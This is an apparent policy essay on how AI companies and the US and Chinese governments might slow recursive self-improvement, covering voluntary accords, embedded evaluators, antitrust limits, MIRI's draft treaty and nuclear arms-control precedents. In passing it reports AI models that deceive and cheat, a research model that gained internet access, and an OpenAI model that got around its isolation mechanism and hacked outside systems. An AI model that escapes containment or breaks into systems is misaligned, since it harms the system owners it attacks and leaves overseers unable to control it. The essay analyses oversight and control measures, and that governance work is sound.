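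Industries have policed themselves successfully before. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports to the utilities' chief executives. An accident at one plant threatened every utility, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. But these utilities had a federal regulator that could shut plants down. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such backing when King and Lenox studied it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), and its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

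### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic did

In mid-September, Amodei published the fullest plan that starts with the companies. It has three steps, each of which needs more parties to agree. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support. The third is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. The steps need not come strictly in order, but a company acting alone can take only the first.

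Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment.

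At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He still regards a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit is a waiting period of the kind described earlier, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives its proposed length as 60 to 90 days.

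Anthropic adopted its own wait at the same time, but set it at 14 days. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

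Rough arithmetic shows why a company might accept a 14-day wait on its own but want a law for a 90-day one. The table shows how much each wait would slow a developer whose development cycle would otherwise take six months or one month. It also shows how much a rival's task length would grow during the wait at METR's 3.6-month doubling time.

| Wait | Pace lost, 180-day cycle | Pace lost, 30-day cycle | Growth in a rival's task length |
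|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 32% | 9% |
| 60 days | 25% | 67% | 46% |
| 90 days | 33% | 75% | 77% |

The last column overstates what the waiting company gives up, since it can keep working with its older models. Even so, a 14-day wait matters little at today's pace, while a 90-day wait could lose a company its lead. Investors did not seem to mind the shorter wait. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

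OpenAI has gone further than this for short periods. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made before and after the restart. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

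These pauses show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work for days at a time while its rivals carry on. They are weaker evidence that it would stop to keep a deal. OpenAI was responding to faults in its own systems, which give a developer good reason to pause whatever its rivals do, and it decided for itself when the danger had passed. In a pause before RSI, a company would have to stop for longer and hold back a model that appeared to be working well, perhaps on somebody else's judgment.

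### Does good practice spread by competition?

Amodei answers the prisoner's dilemma with what he calls the Race to the Top. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals copy it because they want the same recruits, customers and press coverage. He says that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that the effect is stronger for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

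Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run a race to the "top" on safety, and that this draws its rivals into both races. He would find this reasonable if the safety practices at the "top" were good enough, but he considers them woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still get others to improve to some extent, which weakens the case for being in front. He also has a small doubt about the recruiting story, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practices they think it wants to hear about, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

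Safety practices do spread between companies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable frameworks by May 2024. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and recruits can easily see whether a company has a framework. A company that delays a model falls behind its competitors, which also matters to recruits and customers. Competition therefore probably spreads practices that are easy to adopt and easy to see much better than it spreads restraint.

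### The White House Accord

On September 29, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and six companies signed the largest collective promise so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed, as did the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The name uses the term Trump has adopted for AI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fills about a page.

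It asks each company for four layers of control. Under the first, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks whether these controls work and whether someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the other three layers and ensures that the company acts on them.

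Nothing in these terms limits RSI. They include no waiting period, no cap on training and no condition under which anyone has to stop, and they do not name automated research as a danger. The closest provision is the duty to monitor alignment during training, which could catch a faulty model before it helps to build another. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law. They could take up RSI at those meetings, but the accord does not require it.

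The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Its supporters see this as a strength. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it leaves other questions open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

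Wheeler's objection is hard to answer, because the companies already had several of these controls when things went wrong. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had got around an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can formally satisfy the second layer even if management overrules it every time.

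### How earlier promises fared

Companies have made promises like these before. In July 2023, seven of them made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on their public conduct. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study could count only what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores suggest, but undisclosed compliance is of little use to a deal that relies on outsiders being able to check.

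The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, came closer to restraint. Each company promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies, some of which appeared after the February 2025 deadline. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

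Companies then rewrote the policies as competition grew. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, as *Time* reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic's executives argued that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors pressed ahead. Both revisions make restraint depend on what rivals do, as happens in an assurance game when players cannot be sure that others will cooperate.

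Anthropic's offer of June 2026 fits this pattern. The company said it would pause if several well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" verifiably stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Such an offer demands little of a company while the condition looks unlikely to be met. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who has written on algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. The wait and the six-week delay that Anthropic has since adopted are evidence against the most cynical reading, though both are far smaller concessions than a pause would be.

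In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, a panel of outside experts graded eight AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems much more capable than today's. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral judge, but companies with a credible plan for the approach to recursive self-improvement could presumably have shown it to the panel.

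### What would make an embedded evaluator independent?

Embedded evaluators are the most promising answer to this record, because they let outsiders check whether a company is keeping its promises. Amodei cites the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks have those supervisors because the government requires them and backs the requirement with large fines. He thinks Amodei's scheme would be closer to the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop its client's fraud.

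Karpf's worry is largely about evaluators' pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar sums, the money has to come from people invested in the company's success. If they earn a fifth as much for doing the same work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for a job there. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority at Anthropic beyond what the company can revoke.

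METR's record so far is better than that suggests. It publicly disputed Anthropic's view of whether its models had crossed the threshold for automated research, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic also redacted material, and readers could do nothing about it. An auditor that depends on a company's goodwill to speak candidly may not be able to keep doing so when a finding would delay a product worth billions of dollars.

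There is good experimental evidence on who should pay auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund, with a separate body assigning an auditor to each developer.

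An honest evaluator also needs reliable methods. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An evaluator who finds a serious problem must also be able to disclose it, or the company can wait for the contract to end. The accord requires an outside assessor but settles neither issue. It does not specify who pays, what the assessor may see or publish, or whether a company can replace one it dislikes.

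*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a shared standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea follows a July essay by Hassabis, who proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is private, but the law requires most brokers to join it and a federal agency oversees it, so copying it faithfully would require legislation. Tests before deployment would also come too late for recursive self-improvement if "deployment" means public release, because by then a model may have spent months helping to build its successor.

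### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Even if companies trusted one another completely, the law might not let them agree to hold back. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it, because customers end up paying more and getting less. A joint promise to delay better AI models looks a lot like such a deal.

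Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. The law is meant to prevent conduct like that alleged in 1969, when the government charged American carmakers with using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay their introduction. Outsiders might struggle to tell whether an AI pause was protecting the public or the companies' profits.

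Antitrust law allows each company to slow down by itself, as OpenAI did, and allows companies to lobby together for legislation. Courts usually weigh the benefits of shared safety standards against any harm to competition instead of condemning them outright. But it is unclear which agreements are legal, and an analysis in Lawfare argues that this uncertainty discourages frontier developers from cooperating, especially on a coordinated pause. Trump's signature on the accord would not help much, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal encouragement from officials does not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

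The fear of lawsuits soon proved justified. On September 18, days after Amodei's essay and the favourable responses from rival executives, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements do not usually prove an agreement, so the suit may well fail. But successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and with so many subscribers, even a small chance of defeat would worry a company's lawyers.

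Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results or alignment research. It would protect companies less in a pause, because it covers only what the agencies intend to prosecute and does not stop private suits or bind foreign competition authorities.

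A law limiting the pace of development avoids most of the difficulty. If Congress makes every frontier developer wait 90 days, the companies are obeying a law and need no agreement with each other. This may be the best argument for Amodei's turn to legislation. It also means that the private deal most relevant to RSI is the one that most needs government involvement.

### The Asilomar precedent

Scientists have voluntarily paused research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, new toxins or genes from tumour viruses. The following February about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They ended the moratorium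 for most experiments, provided laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk, and advised against a few of the most dangerous.

No breach of the moratorium came to light, although nobody was inspecting laboratories. It lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, so scientists gave up little by obeying it. Few laboratories had the skills and materials to break it, and most of those relied on public grants. A scientist who published forbidden results would have revealed the breach to the people who decided on their next grant. Public rules soon followed, when the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that bound everyone it funded.

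Commercial competition soon tested those rules. Genentech, one of the first companies to commercialise the technique, was founded in 1976, and several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin. In 1977 the journalist Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had used carrier DNA that the institutes had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The rules had official force by the time of the breach, but there was also much to gain from cloning the gene first.

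AI companies in 2026 resemble the insulin teams more than they resemble Berg's colleagues in 1974. Their investors expect growth, they can keep results inside the company, and the research they would have to give up may be the most valuable they have. Asilomar does support a short, narrow moratorium until public rules are in place, especially where a funder or regulator can take over within a year or two.

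### Applying the five tests

The accord includes most of the leading American developers, though not Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, whose leaders signed the employees' letter. It includes no Chinese or European developer, so the size of the American lead limits how long a private slowdown can last. A private deal could also cover work inside the companies, since embedded evaluators can see internal deployment, but so far only Anthropic has announced a waiting period for its own research.

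Commitments between companies could become relatively easy to verify, because companies can grant access that no foreign inspector would get. An independent evaluator could confirm to rivals that a company was keeping its promise without revealing the company's research, which would also reduce the antitrust risk of sharing information directly. Rivals would still have to trust an evaluator chosen by the company under inspection. It is harder to say whether evaluators could do the same across borders.

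The weakest part of commitments between companies is the consequences for breaking them. A promise that is only morally binding carries no fine. Companies could in theory write penalties into a contract, but a court would not enforce a contract that violated antitrust law. Karpf mentions the view of Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, which might cover a broken safety promise. California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can penalise false statements about following them. A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons, so the law does more to make companies honest about their policies than to restrain them.

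Companies' freedom to rewrite their commitments also makes private deals fragile. OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened a promise without breaking any law, and both had a respectable argument for doing so. The pressure to weaken promises will be greatest shortly before RSI, when a delay of a few weeks would set a company back the most.

Karpf asks who can legitimately set the pace. He accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make its competitors adopt practices it already has, and that Anthropic will revise them when they get in its way. He wrote this in September, and it fits the November proposals less well, since a legal wait of 60 to 90 days is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic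 has imposed on itself. But his more basic question about who should set the pace still applies, because even a sincere and generous company has no mandate to decide how much risk everybody else should bear.

Many people who work in these companies seem to agree that the decision isn't theirs alone. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks only for Washington to back work with other countries on the technology and institutions that pacing would need. It does not ask for a pause. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes one reader of the letter who compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the car. Another reader liked the idea but did not know how to measure the speed limit.

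The signatories differ on how much companies can do first. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the effort "works only if it is done internationally", and that a bad implementation could make things worse. These views are compatible if companies build and test the tools while governments negotiate who must use them. But a company that follows Schulman's advice today cannot bring in a Chinese developer, and only governments can offer Beijing anything in return.

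## Would an agreement between the United States and China be enough?

The United States and China have authority over almost every developer that could reach recursive self-improvement first. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) puts the American share of known AI supercomputer performance at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. Those figures are from early 2025 and cover only part of the world's capacity, but no third country was close.

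The most detailed proposal for a deal between the two countries comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. China's participation would therefore make the pause last perhaps four times as long, and it's hard to think of another country whose participation would extend it as much.

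Two governments also have fewer interests to reconcile and only one relationship to manage, compared with 190 among twenty governments. This matters most after the signing, because a limit on AI will need frequent revision as compute grows and algorithms improve, and every extra party with a veto slows each revision.

Finally, Washington and Beijing can get other countries to follow their agreement. Between them they can offer or withhold chips, market access and security guarantees, and few governments could risk defying both at once. These arguments all assume that the two want the same thing, and so far they have put very little in writing.

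### What the two governments have agreed

In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Four months later, nobody had signed anything, and chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Chinese state radio reported that the first exchange took place within the existing trade talks, just before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September (总台环球资讯广播, *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心*, 2026).

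After the visit, each government published its own account of the results. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House fact sheet on the main points. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of eight outcomes, with AI seventh.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
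| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", a term it says both leaders agreed to use | "AI" throughout, with no item on terminology |
| Dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Limit on development | None | None |

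The two versions match closely in substance, which is some evidence that officials negotiated the wording. But the governments used different terms for what they were discussing. The difference is harmless while they are only exchanging views, but it would matter in a treaty. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond today's, and a limit on those would be a very different promise from a limit on AI in general.

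The incident channel is the more practical of the two results. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face got into Chinese systems, Beijing might take the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick explanation could prevent a crisis. Stan recounts that at the talks before the summit, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A channel also helps only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

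According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. That assessment seems right. The governments also described the purpose of the talks differently. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other" and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). White House science office director Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

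### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Trump said afterwards that they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest on both sides, without going into what it meant. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

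Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In that respect it was a step back from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that much narrower promise in its written account of the meeting.

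The written record therefore consists of a dialogue, a channel and a date for the next exchange. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports an agreement to draw up an action plan, but that plan is for the relationship as a whole. None of these texts limits RSI.

The phrase that comes closest to restricting RSI is "always under human control", from Beijing's account of the September talks, which Stan (2026) used as a title. China repeated the idea after Shenzhen. Taken literally, it would rule out full RSI. But one government's summary of a conversation is not binding, and a developer could say that its models were under human control as long as an employee could switch them off.

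Trump's position is unclear. Before the September meeting, he posted that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen talks, he again rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His statements could be reconciled with the talks if he opposes international rules but would accept a private understanding with Xi. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) describes the gap between the talks and his public statements in much the same way.

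### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full agreement, with commentary, to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely. They want the halt to begin before AI systems can automate AI research, so the agreement would apply before RSI even though its title refers to superintelligence, a later danger.

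The draft's central provision bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out training models like DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download in 2025 and which took roughly four and five times the permitted compute, respectively. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones at that scale.

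A second provision would require members to find existing AI chips, track new ones and keep any group larger than 16 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The chip rule is therefore quite good at preventing secret runs large enough to be banned, but a patient owner could easily do unapproved runs in the range meant to be monitored.

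The third provision, and the most controversial, restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. By the estimate they use, that requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over four years of research, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to reach today would take 10^22, and the training run would need no approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

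Governments would check compliance with the research rules by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. The authors think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in the medium-sized runs, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

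Breaches would first bring diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project, which could include sabotage or military force. The restrictions would last until researchers had, for example, a many-year record of solving alignment problems. The authors think this could take decades.

### Why it starts from two states, and what critics object to

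The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement, which could later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI. Other countries could join without a seat on the council. Countries in the agreement would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those outside it would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly sanctions.

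The best-known plan for a US-Chinese deal, by Scher and colleagues, starts with those two states because they have the power, and because a small council can change the rules quickly. But Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries", and they treat the two-state core as a way of reaching a global agreement.

Amodei raises the most basic objection, that such a halt would be neither possible nor good. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will did not exist when they wrote, but argue that leaders who took even a 10% chance of extinction seriously would find it. That may be too optimistic, because a leader who starts to take superintelligence seriously may conclude that winning matters more than ever, as the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics showed.

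A related objection is that a long halt is unnecessary because AI systems could do the alignment research. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents on a safety problem gives this objection more weight than it had in 2025. The paper responds that early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with them. The experiment doesn't refute that response, since people still chose the problem and defined success.

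Others fear the powers that enforcement would require. Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and a regime that tracks chips, approves training runs and interviews scientists is a fair example of what he has in mind. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse because it could give one to ten people control of an aligned superintelligence. This reply fits somewhat awkwardly with the rest of their case, because if alignment is as hard as they believe, those people are unlikely to control anything. The reply works better for readers who expect alignment to succeed, but they have less reason to want the halt.

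The 2025 draft agreement came with a warning that once developers had trained AI that could substantially automate AI research, limits on training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which is much more intrusive. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the world is already close to that point or past it. An agreement on recursive self-improvement signed in 2027 would probably need rules about running models that the 2025 draft leaves out.

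### What held between Washington and Moscow

The nuclear rivals tried both informal and formal restraint.

| Restraint | What it limited | Inspections on site | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Nuclear explosions | None | Moscow resumed testing |
| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Until 2001 | Washington withdrew, accusing Moscow of a breach |
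| START I, 1991–2009 | Strategic warheads and their missiles and bombers | Yes | It expired, and New START followed |
| New START, 2010–26 | The same, at lower levels | Until 2020 | Moscow suspended it in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |

The nuclear testing moratorium is the closest parallel to an informal deal on AI. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva, but no written agreement bound them. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. France, which had made no promise to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union later cited the French tests to justify its own.

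At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and on September 1 it did. It set off more than 50 nuclear explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. A series that size takes long preparation, which the Soviets had done in secret during the moratorium. The United States tested underground within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. President Kennedy said the experience had taught Americans "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

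The Soviets broke the moratorium openly, because other countries could detect large explosions from far away, but the Americans failed to see them preparing. With AI, both the violation and the preparation would be harder to detect, because a training run causes no explosion and a country can prepare by building data centres that it would want anyway. An informal pause between Washington and Beijing would have the same weakness as the moratorium, since the side that used the pause to prepare would have a head start whenever it ended.

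The INF Treaty did much better. It led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles by 1991. American inspectors permanently monitored the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Because the treaty banned a whole class of weapon, a single missile was proof of a breach, without any argument about totals. A flat ban on training above a threshold would have the same advantage over a quota.

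The INF Treaty also required the Soviets to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. They accepted this partly because the smaller American force in Europe could hit Soviet territory within minutes. A country that is ahead in numbers may therefore give up that advantage if it fears the other side's programme enough. A deal on RSI would require roughly the same of the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead.

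The treaty's end is less encouraging. Washington publicly accused Moscow of a violation in 2014, and Moscow denied it. No neutral body existed to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew five years later. American officials also complained that China, which was never a party, had long been building missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

START I survived the collapse of the Soviet Union five months after the signing. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet obligations. The treaty had detailed definitions, regular data exchanges and frequent inspections, so officials on both sides could keep it going while the politics changed completely.

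These precedents favour a written agreement with inspections over an understanding between presidents. But INF and START limited things that governments owned and inspectors could count. The test moratorium limited what rivals could *learn*, as restraint before RSI would, and it was the one that failed fastest. (The 1963 treaty that followed it banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because the parties couldn't agree on inspections for underground ones.)

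### Chips as a bargaining issue

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Washington wants to keep these controls and Beijing wants them lifted, so the controls are both the largest obstacle to a deal and the most valuable concession the United States could offer. For now Washington is tightening them. It added restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance.

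Amodei thinks the controls strengthen the United States' bargaining position. If, as he holds, companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, a longer lead gives them more time for safety work. China would also have less to gain from refusing a deal if it had fewer chips. Gan's model lends this some support, because in it a follower with more compute catches up sooner and is harder to deter from cheating.

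Opponents of the controls argue that they are becoming less effective and do damage in the meantime. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators broadly agreed that more curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in chip sales, has made a similar argument in the United States. If they are right, the controls also make a later agreement harder to check. Chips are easiest to track when a few well-known companies make them all, and outsiders would know much less about a separate Chinese supply chain.

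Both sides of this argument could be right at different times. Controls plausibly widen the American lead for some years and then lose their effect as Chinese production improves. If so, their bargaining value is falling, and they are best traded before China stops needing what they block. They also give Washington leverage only if it would lift them, because Beijing has no reason to make concessions if it expects the controls to remain regardless.

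The United States could sell China chips only for data centres that inspectors can monitor. China would get computing power for ordinary uses, and the United States would learn where the chips were. This fits the MIRI draft, which offers members access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. But a country that later expelled the inspectors would keep the chips.

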